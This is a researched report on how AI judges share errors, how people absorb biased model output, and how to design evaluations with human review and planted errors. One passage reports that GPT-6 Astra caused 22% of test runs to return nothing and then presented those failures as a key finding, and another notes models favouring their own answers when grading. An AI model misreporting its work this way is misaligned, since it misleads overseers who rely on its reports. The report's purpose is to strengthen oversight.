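Much of this could happen because judges grade answers against their own mistaken beliefs. A judge that wrongly believes a city capped its rents in 2017 will accept "2017" from another model and reject "2019", the correct year. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the effect by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each judge tended to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

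Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on a four-option test, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. Among 349 models on a test with up to ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

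Random choice is a low baseline for agreement. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so when two unrelated test takers both answer wrongly, they would choose the same option more than a third of the time. These percentages therefore don't show how much models have copied from one another or learned from the same text. For someone choosing a second judge, though, a mistake that both judges make matters whatever its cause.

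More capable models also tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions accounted for little of the increase. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for whether models shared a company and, where known, an architecture and size. Both studies used models available by early 2025, and neither established why the errors become more similar. If the trend has continued, a stronger second judge may make fewer errors than a weak one, but those errors may be more like the first judge's.

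### Models that judge their own work

A model grading its own output has all the habits that shaped that output. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models favoured their own answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that the group expects of its employees, so a model that approves its own work on such tasks will often approve work below that standard.

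An earlier round of these tests shows why self-review can fail. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge with the same misunderstanding could easily praise that finding.

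A model might prefer its own work because it recognises the style, because it misses the faults it made while writing, or because it favours the way language models write in general. A developer can test the last explanation by having several models judge the same pairs of human and machine work without telling them who wrote which. If only the model that wrote the machine version prefers it, the problem is self-preference in the narrow sense. If all the models prefer the machine version to better human work, replacing the judge with another model won't solve the problem.

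### When two judges accept the same false claim

All these measurements require knowing the correct answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how much of the overlap a developer can detect without knowing them. They studied a simple case in which two models separately judge whether each claim in a list is true. False agreement occurs when both accept a false claim.

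Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let φ be the correlation between those errors. Then

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, false agreement would be 0.5% if their errors were unrelated and about 2.5% if φ were 0.3. It can't exceed 5%, which it would reach if the first model accepted every false claim that the second does.

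The formula also shows why a developer shouldn't choose a second judge only because its errors differ from the first's. Suppose the developer replaces the 5% model with one that accepts 20% of false claims but whose errors have only a 0.1 correlation with the first model's. False agreement rises from 2.5% to 3.2%, because the new judge's extra mistakes outweigh its greater independence.

### Testing with opposite claims

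Without correct answers, a developer can't calculate *p*₁, *p*₂ or φ. Gorbett and colleagues instead use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, even if the developer doesn't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one and so share an error.

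In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in six of those both also accept the true claim. The real rate of false agreement is 10%, but the developer can see only the six pairs in which both models contradict themselves, so the test shows only that the rate is at least 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Its verdicts are consistent, so the developer can't distinguish them from those of a model that judged the pair correctly.

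Further analysis of the verdicts cannot reveal those four errors, because the verdicts would be the same if the claim both models accepted were true. Without labels, a developer knows only that the rate of false agreement lies between the rate of double contradictions and the rate at which both models accept a common claim. If the two models accepted a common claim in 80 of the 100 pairs, there could be anywhere from six to 80 shared errors.

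The test is worst at detecting settled misconceptions. A model that has learned the wrong year for the rent cap will accept "The cap began in 2017" and reject "The cap did not begin in 2017", so it will pass every time, and so will a second judge that learned the same wrong year. The test is better at finding judges that accept whatever they read, because they accept both a statement and its negation.

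Gorbett and colleagues compared the certified errors with the actual ones on four datasets. The 15 open models, from five families, answered "yes" too often, and double contradictions accounted for 71% to 98% of their false agreement. When the researchers corrected for this by making the models accept fewer claims, that share fell to between 30% and 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of corrected models both accepted were false, and the test could certify a minimum of 2% to 11%.

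The two statements in each pair also have to contradict each other. "The medicine is safe for most adults" and "The medicine is dangerous for some adults" can both be true, so accepting both isn't a mistake. If a language model writes the pairs, someone should check a sample before treating any contradiction as certain.

### Reading internal activity and mixing model families

A model's internal activity can contain information missing from its answers. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also tested probes. A probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled claims, that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. Probes on two models might disagree even where the models' written answers agree.

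To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers made the answers and the probes accept equal numbers of claims. False agreement occurred on 13.3% of false claims for the answers and 9.1% for one type of probe. Almost all of the improvement came from greater accuracy. The overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the extra overlap from correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for this type of probe. For a second type of probe, it was clearly higher than for the answers.

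Reading internal activity therefore gave a more accurate judge, but not a more independent one. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims and the models answered without such training. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, so the probes seldom contradicted themselves. On three datasets, the opposite-claim test certified only 5% to 39% of their shared errors.

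Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With the first type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more from measuring a particular pair than from checking which companies made the models.

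Kohli's panel supports the same conclusion. Its models were only slightly more correlated within families than across them, and the three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two models from OpenAI.

Probes were more useful for deciding which agreements to check. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes had accepted by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. About 23% of the most doubtful tenth were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. This ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

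They also trained a detector on known cases of false agreement. On familiar data with the first type of probe, it ranked a false agreement above a correct one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On new datasets this fell to about 65%, and for some pairs of models the detector did worse than guessing. A detector using one model's internal activity did as well as one using the activity of both, so shared errors had no joint pattern for it to find.

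### Shared instructions in a debt-covenant study

Even judges with different training can share errors if they work from the same instructions and passages. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) found this in a system built for accounting research. Four open models had to flag annual reports from US companies that stated a numerical limit in a debt covenant (a condition set by a lender), such as a maximum leverage ratio of 4.0. Software selected passages from 15,600 reports, and all four models received the same passages and instructions.

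Gun first changed one rule without rerunning the models. Under the original rule, only limits in the body of the report counted, and each model flagged about 20% to 22% of reports. When Gun also counted limits in the attached loan contracts, each model's share of flagged reports rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.30 points, and Cohen's kappa rose slightly for all six pairs.

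The choice of rule affected a result that researchers might publish. Disclosure of these limits rose by about 13 points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 when only the body of each report was counted, but by less than 8 when the attached contracts were included. The four models agreed with one another about equally well under both rules, so their agreement couldn't have revealed that the measured trend depended on the rule.

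To find errors that all four models shared, Gun had two outside models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read 420 complete filings, including the attached contracts.

| Verdict of the four models | Filings read | Filings that stated a limit |
|---|---|---|
| All four said yes | 140 | 138 |
| The models disagreed | 60 | 48 |
| All four said no | 220 | 16 |

Gun weighted the sample to represent all the filings, added some misses found in another check, and estimated that about 5% of the unanimous "no" verdicts were wrong. All four models missed the limit in about one in eight of the filings that stated one. Reviewing only the cases where the models disagreed would not have found these filings.

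The 16 missed limits in the sample all trace back to rules that the four models shared:

- In eight cases, the clause was of a kind that Gun wanted to count but the instructions didn't ask for.
- In five, the software hadn't selected the relevant passage.
- In two, the contract gave the limit as a formula, which the software didn't count as a number.
- In one, all four models found the limit, but the software rejected their quotations because the sentence ran across a page break.

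A fifth model in the same system would probably have missed most of these too. When Gun later ran two more models on the same passages, the attached contracts again raised the number of flagged reports but hardly changed how often the models disagreed. The size of the problem depends on which covenants count, however. If only the plainest type does, about 1% of unanimous "no" verdicts were wrong.

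Another shared rule did affect agreement. It discarded limits that a model had classified as something other than a debt covenant, and removing it reduced disagreement by 1.7 to 2.9 points. But the rule also hid errors that all the models shared. In 56 filings, it discarded limits that all four models had extracted, and the outside readers found a genuine covenant in every one. The models usually mistook the covenant for a regulatory capital requirement. Gun suspects that the instructions contributed, because they described such requirements using terms that also appear in loan covenants.

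The two outside readers are also language models, so their agreement on 410 of the 420 filings doesn't prove they are right. If both overlooked a limit that the four models also missed, the 5% estimate is too low. The readers did have the advantage of seeing the full filings and answering Gun's actual question. Gun also labelled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' verdicts. On the 30 clauses with a settled answer, Gun agreed with that answer 24 times, disagreed twice and was undecided four times.

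In a further check, Gun had 12 other models answer a broader question about covenants in 500 documents. All 12 contradicted the outside Anthropic reader on 11 documents. Gun read those 11 and found that the reader was wrong on seven and the 12 models were wrong on two, with two unclear. When a panel disagrees with its reference, a developer should therefore check the source before deciding which to believe.

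### When a jury helps

Panels can still be very useful for some tasks. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different families solve problems without seeing one another's work, and took the most common answer. The panel did much better on mathematics than on science or general knowledge.

| Test | All four gave the same wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agreed |
|---|---|---|
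| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 0.4% of questions | 99.5% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice in many subjects | 14.3% | 70.2% |

On MATH-500, the models all gave the same answer on 85% of the problems, so a developer could accept most of the answers with little risk. The GPQA result is less certain because it comes from only about 26 unanimous answers. The panel's most common answer was right on 37% of all GPQA questions, so stronger models might give different results.

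Liu explains the difference by how widely wrong answers scatter. Let *s* be the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. For *M* models,

chance of a unanimous mistake = chance that all *M* are wrong × *s*^*M*.

Suppose all four models fail on the same 10% of problems, and each independently picks the most popular wrong answer with probability *s*. If *s* is 0.5, they all agree on that answer in about 0.6% of problems. If *s* is 0.9, they do so in about 6.6%. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so *s* tends to be low unless there is a common trap. But when judges decide only whether an answer is acceptable, there is just one possible wrong verdict, so *s* is 1 and they all make the same mistake on the full 10%.

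The number of effective votes can understate a jury's value. In Liu's experiments, the errors of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than in Kohli's panel, so four such models have only about 1.7 effective votes. Yet on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the AIME, the four-model jury was right 70.0% of the time, while taking the most common of 32 answers from a single model was right 43.3% of the time. The number of effective votes depends only on whether each model is right or wrong, so it leaves out the benefit of models giving different wrong answers. Stronger members don't fully explain the jury's advantage, because panels of distinct models still led by 12.5 to 16.7 points when Liu compared panels of equal size with equally accurate members.

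Solving the problem separately also worked better than grading finished answers. On the same competition, Liu took 12 solutions to each problem from one model and compared ways of choosing among them. When the model scored its own solutions, its choice was right 30.0% of the time. Picking the most common answer among the 12 was right 36.7% of the time, and using other models' independent answers to choose was right 56.7% of the time, the best result possible with those solutions. A developer who wants a second opinion on a calculation should therefore ask the second model to do it before seeing the first model's answer.

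Juries also have an advantage when nobody knows which model is the best judge. Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the panel on every test, but identifying that judge required knowing the correct answers. Liu acknowledges that a jury may not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. If votes count equally, several weak models can then overrule a good one.

Some of the unanimous mistakes on GPQA came from habits that all the models had learned. Sometimes every model gave a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use instead of the unit the question required. Adding another model trained on the same textbooks would probably have made the wrong answer look more certain. Developers can check fewer answers when the models agree, but they still need to check a random sample of those answers against an outside reference.

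## Measuring how far people trust a biased model

An error that every model judge misses causes harm when people act on it. The third claim in the laundering charge is that people trust a biased verdict more when it comes from a machine. A test of this claim has to show people the same verdicts, attributed sometimes to a machine and sometimes to a person.

### How people learned a network's bias

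*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports such a test, using a task that has right answers. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, one array at a time for half a second, and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but the participants called 53% of them sad.

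The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It called 65% of new, equally balanced arrays sad, a bias of 15 percentage points (the share of "sad" answers minus 50%). To find out why the bias had grown, they trained the network again on other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Labels' accuracy | Labels' bias | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
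| Correct | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct, except for 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random, with a slight bias | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The last three sets of labels had the same three-point bias. When the labels were otherwise correct, the network only copied the bias. When they were otherwise random, it called every array sad, because the bias was the only pattern to learn. Cleaner labels would therefore have limited the damage in this task even if nobody had noticed the bias.

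Another 50 people then judged 150 arrays alone and 300 more with the network trained on the participants' answers. For each of those 300, they answered first, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Alone, they called 49.9% of arrays sad. With the network, 56.3% of their first answers were "sad", rising to 61.4% by the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same array, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

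### Separating the output from its name

Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in place of the network. A second group studied 100 of the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. They called 54.8% of the arrays sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's 53%. When a third group worked with the second group's answers, its own first answers hardly changed.

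This doesn't show whether the network had more influence because its answers were more biased or because people knew it was a machine. The researchers therefore ran two more groups of 50, telling one that the network's answers came from a person and the other that people's answers came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers |
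|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

Labeling answers "AI" nearly doubled how often people deferred to the network and nearly tripled how often they deferred to other people. This is direct evidence for the third claim. Some extra trust in the network was reasonable, since it was right 66% of the time and the people who trained it were right 63% of the time. But other people's answers received the same deference when they were labeled "AI", although the label made them no more accurate.

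The name had a weaker effect on what people learned. Its influence on their first answers grew over the session but was not statistically significant when averaged over all the blocks, while the effect of the source was. The network's answers were more biased than the human ones and came from a single, steady source. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

People also misjudged how much a model had influenced them. In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, but the biased one had shifted their judgements just as much. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much a model influences them.

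A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers requested photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, before and after briefly viewing these images. White men rose from 32% of their choices to 38%. Among participants who viewed abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. Because the question has no right answer, the shift is clearer evidence of influence than of error. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long any of these effects last.

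### Choosing job candidates with a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied a decision with higher stakes. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five men to interview for a job. Four of the men were equally qualified: two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants therefore had to favour one group by choosing both of its candidates and only one from the other.

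Each person chose once without AI and then three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either matched the rate at which three real language models had favoured white candidates or favoured non-white candidates at that same rate. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates than non-white ones.

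| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Under severe bias, they resisted a little. The study measured how closely people followed the AI, but not whether they followed it because it was a machine, since nobody received the same recommendations from a human. The candidates were also equally good, so people could follow the advice without choosing a worse one. They might resist more if the AI passed over someone who was clearly better.

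The participants had little chance of spotting the bias, since each saw only one set of severely biased recommendations. Even an AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time. A reviewer who sees one case at a time can find nothing wrong with any of them, even if the model favours the same group in every case.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing. This test, common in workplace bias training, measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status. The University of Washington's summary of the study said that bias fell 13% among those who took the test first, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Although task order had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' test scores also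 did not predict their choices.

A low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations unimportant, a severe bias changed choices by an average of only 4% when it matched racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. This exploratory analysis suggests that sceptics discount a bias they expect but still follow an unexpected one.

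### What human review can catch

Employers and regulators often rely on human review to catch a model's biases. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect fundamental rights. But human review does little to catch biases if the reviewers defer to the model.

Job experience doesn't seem to solve this. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had actually performed. Some decided alone, some had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and others had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying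 on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as often as others followed the fair AI.

The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. The European Commission (2025), whose research centre ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Real recruiters have done better in at least one setting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters' lists had a fairer gender balance than the AI's, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. However, the software hid candidates' names, photos and gender. Recruiters also chose when to use the suggestions, so the jobs may have differed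 in other ways. The result still makes it plausible that reviewers help more when they have to look for alternatives than when they only approve a list.

Reviewers also catch some kinds of error much better than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, but the researchers had planted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only if they understood the reporting rules. A reviewer who reliably corrects slips can therefore still share the model's misunderstanding of the task.

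People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no clear difference. Reviewers who had to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy barely changed (68%, against 66% for those who only had to click), but an organisation most worried about missing errors should make rejecting a verdict as easy as accepting it.

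### An experiment on real users

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to prove a model unduly influenced a particular reviewer if nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. An experiment avoids this problem by comparing randomly assigned groups of reviewers.

Suppose a company's staff review a model's verdicts on job applications. The evaluator can use old applications, so that no real applicant suffers, and proceed as follows:

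1. Collect cases with outside references, such as verdicts from specialists who never saw the model's. Include counterfactual pairs with, say, different surnames.
2. Assign reviewers at random to receive no advice, advice described as the model's, or the same advice described as experienced colleagues'.
3. Make some of the advice wrong, both in the direction of the suspected bias and in other ways.
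4. Record each reviewer's decision before and after seeing the advice.
5. Give reviewers new cases without advice before the experiment, at the end and several weeks later, to see whether they have learned the bias and kept it.

Two error rates from Beck and colleagues can help measure this trust. *Undercorrection* is the share of wrong advice that reviewers accept, and *overcorrection* is the share of right advice that they reject. If undercorrection is 30% when advice is attributed to a colleague and 50% when the same advice is attributed to "the model", the model label has added 20 percentage points. Comparing overcorrection in the same way shows whether reviewers also accept more of the right advice when it carries the model label.

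More deference can improve decisions overall while harming one group. In an invented example, reviewers initially disagree with the advice on 100 ordinary applications and 100 from applicants with unfamiliar surnames. They defer 20% of the time when they think the advice comes from colleagues and 50% when they think it comes from the model.

| | Advice is right | Net change in correct decisions, "colleagues" | Net change in correct decisions, "model" |
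|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applications | 60 of 100 | +4 | +10 |
| Unfamiliar surnames | 20 of 100 | −12 | −30 |

For ordinary applications, deferring to the model half of the time corrects 30 decisions and makes 20 correct ones wrong, so trusting the model more improves accuracy. For applicants with unfamiliar surnames, it corrects only 10 and makes 40 wrong. If such surnames are rare, the company's overall accuracy will rise even though accuracy for these applicants falls, so the evaluator has to report the groups separately.

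The evaluator needs about 350 disagreements under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in how often people give way. More are needed if the disagreements come from only a few reviewers. Some reviewers are told a false source for the advice, so the evaluator should get ethical approval and explain the deception afterwards.

### How a model's suggestions become new labels

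A model's labels often become training data after people review them. A company may have people correct the labels and then treat the result as human judgement when it trains or tests the next model.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how this affects a test. Crowdworkers labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When other workers could see GPT-4's proposals, they chose 81 to 87% of them, depending on how the proposals were displayed.

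The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, a standard measure on which 1 is perfect. The same answers scored an average of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Llama 3.1's score rose about as much when the researchers used labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

All five readers agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without help. When they saw its suggestions, they all agreed with up to 38%. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of quality would have preferred the assisted labels. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Unassisted readers found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while readers who saw the suggestions found 19.

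These themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so the assisted labels aren't necessarily worse, but they can't serve as an independent check on the model that suggested them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. This doesn't contradict the face experiment, because the other workers saw suggestions with no stated source rather than ones attributed to a person.

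A bias can grow or fade as it goes round this loop. Suppose a model's bias is *A* times the bias in its training labels, and people who work with the model acquire a fraction *H* of its bias. If their judgements become the next labels, each round multiplies the bias by

*A* × *H*.

In the face experiment, a bias of 3 points in the labels became 15 points in the network, so *A* was about 5. People's first answers then shifted by 6.4 points, so *H* was about 0.43. The product of *A* and *H* is about 2, so the next set of labels would be about twice as biased as the first. With labels that were correct apart from the bias, *A* was only 1. If *H* stayed the same, the bias would shrink by more than half each round.

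This calculation is only an illustration, because Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the influenced answers, and neither number would stay constant as the bias grew. It still suggests two interventions, making the labels more accurate and limiting how much people absorb from the model.

A developer can record whether people labeled each example before or after seeing the model's suggestion, and keep labels made afterward out of the test set. Asking people to answer before they see the suggestion helps but is not enough, because those first answers also became biased in the face experiment. Some test labels should come from people who have not worked with the model.

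### Who answers for the decision

Cegłowski's original complaint was partly about programmers disclaiming responsibility. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, develop that complaint into a separate charge. By their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when five things are true:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It makes sure that another process, person or body helps bring about the results.
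3. It presents that other party as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. It therefore fails to account properly for what happened.

Their simplest example involves no technology. A department chair wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face its supporters. She gives the decision to a committee she has filled with people who agree with her, then tells the supporters that the committee decided. Even if abolishing the subject was right, the supporters can no longer get her real reasons from her. A chair who set up the same committee because she believed in shared decisions would not be laundering her agency.

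The Houston school district used a company's software to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and dismissed 20 to 25% of the teachers rated ineffective in the first three years. The teachers could not check their scores. The district told them that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's. It defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but this defense didn't show that any particular teacher was ineffective. A court found that the district had violated the teachers' right to due process.

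Rubel and colleagues contrast this with the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The judge cited a risk score from the program COMPAS, but also gave reasons based on Loomis's conduct and history. The state's supreme court allowed this and ruled that such scores need independent support. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the court did not launder its agency, because it remained answerable for the sentence. They admit that the judge may have found the reasons after seeing the score. The dot experiment makes that worry more serious, because people there misjudged what had influenced them, and a judge can likewise be sincere but wrong about what caused a decision.

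Bias laundering concerns where a prejudice came from and whether people can see it, while agency laundering concerns whether anyone takes responsibility for a decision. Rubel and colleagues consider agency laundering broad enough to include bias laundering, and that fits cases where someone uses a model to avoid blame. But a company could explain and take responsibility for every choice it made and still unknowingly pass on its raters' prejudice. A manager could also use an unbiased model to avoid blame.

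Testing a model's outputs can't reveal agency laundering. An evaluator has to find out who chose the model's prediction target, training data and cutoff, and whether those people will defend their choices. The definition can also cover human review. If a company knows that its reviewers nearly always approve the model's verdicts, and then blames a reviewer for a bad verdict, it is using that reviewer as the chair used her committee.

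### The case for using the algorithm

Working with a model can make people more accurate as well as more biased. In the dot experiment, working with the accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a follow-up where 50 people worked only with that algorithm, the error fell by 3.6 points. As in the face task, they gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so the improvement was in their own judgement. If a company responded to the risk of bias by removing an accurate model, its staff would lose this benefit.

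An algorithm can also make discrimination easier to prove. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that people accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons or not know them. Nobody can rerun a hiring committee's decision with one detail of the application changed, but an investigator can do this with an algorithm as often as necessary, as Collier did at St George's. The investigator doesn't need to understand the code.

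Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the *screener*, which scores applicants, from the *trainer*, the procedure that builds the screener from data. An investigator with access to both can ask whether a gap between groups comes from the outcome chosen for prediction, the information the trainer used or the rule it produced. The gap may also reflect disadvantages applicants faced earlier, such as worse schools.

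An algorithm can correct for a human bias. If teachers write weaker recommendations for students of one race than those students deserve, an algorithm can learn that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions. It needs data on applicants' race to do this, although the law may forbid using race this way. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite their earlier study of New York courts, which estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of defendants jailed before trial by 42% without increasing crime, and that Black and Hispanic defendants would have benefited most.

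These advantages depend on access to the training data and other components, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to keep both and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Houston's teachers lacked this kind of access because the company treated its scoring method as a trade secret.

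When people use an algorithm to help make decisions, good records can show every case in which a person overrode it. The records can also show how often reviewers who agreed with the algorithm would have decided differently alone, but only if those reviewers recorded a decision before seeing its output.

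## Putting the evaluation together and testing it with planted errors

Reviewers will record a decision before seeing a model's output only if someone has asked them to. Most of the other checks also need planning, including who will carry out each one, in what order, and which results will stop a release.

Suppose a company has used contractors' ratings to train an assistant that answers tenants' questions about rent rules. In a trial, the same contractors approved most of its answers, and the company wants to know how many of the approved answers are wrong. Specialists in housing law will check a random sample against outside references, mainly city ordinances.

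### What to settle before the first result

The company first writes down which answers the result will describe, what counts as an error, how many answers the specialists will check and who settles a dispute about a reference. It also lists the kinds of answer in which it suspects a blind spot, such as confident statements of a year, and will report those separately. Then it sets three limits for release:

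- The error rate among all approved answers must be below 3%, on a cautious estimate.
- The error rate for each listed kind of answer must be below 6%, on the same basis.
- The specialists must find at least 90% of the planted errors, which are known faults that someone inserts on purpose to see whether the evaluation finds them.

These numbers reflect a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer does, so a company whose assistant gave doses of medicine would need much lower ones. Choosing them early matters more than their exact values, because once 12 errors have turned up, somebody will argue that four of them were trivial or that 5% was always acceptable.

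The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives outside evaluators similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start. If they later adjust the procedure, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

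The table puts the checks in order.

| Step | Who does it | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the plan and set the limits | The person who will decide on release, with specialists and some of the people affected | An important kind of question has no usable reference |
| 2. Check the ratings with known-answer items, repeated items and comparisons between groups | Data staff, using specialists' labels | Most raters fail the same kind of item and nobody has corrected the labels |
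| 3. Run counterfactual pairs on the raters, the reward model and the finished model | Evaluators who did not train the model | A feature that shouldn't matter changes more of the finished model's verdicts than the control pairs do |
| 4. Draw fresh answers and plant errors among them | Someone who will not check the answers | The sample leaves out a listed kind of answer |
| 5. Compare the answers with the references | Specialists who have not seen the ratings | Too many errors, or too many planted errors missed |
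| 6. If model judges grade the remaining answers, count their effective votes | Evaluators | The judges share errors and nobody has checked a sample of their unanimous verdicts |
| 7. Run an experiment with users | Researchers outside the product team | Users accept many more wrong answers on a listed topic when they think a model wrote them |
| 8. Decide | A manager who doesn't answer for the launch date | Any failure above that nobody has corrected and retested |

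The ratings come first because they are easiest to correct before the model has learned from them. Steps 3 to 7 have to use the version the company intends to release, since any further training can change the results. A small company may not have enough staff to separate every role, but at least the person who plants the errors shouldn't also look for them, and the person who corrects the model shouldn't write the questions for the retest.

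### How many answers to check

The specialists check 300 approved answers. If they found no errors, the company still couldn't conclude that there were none. With a true error rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 random answers is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The company could therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A convenient approximation for this limit is 3 divided by the number of answers. It also shows how little a small group can prove, because finding no errors among 60 answers would leave room for a rate of 5%.

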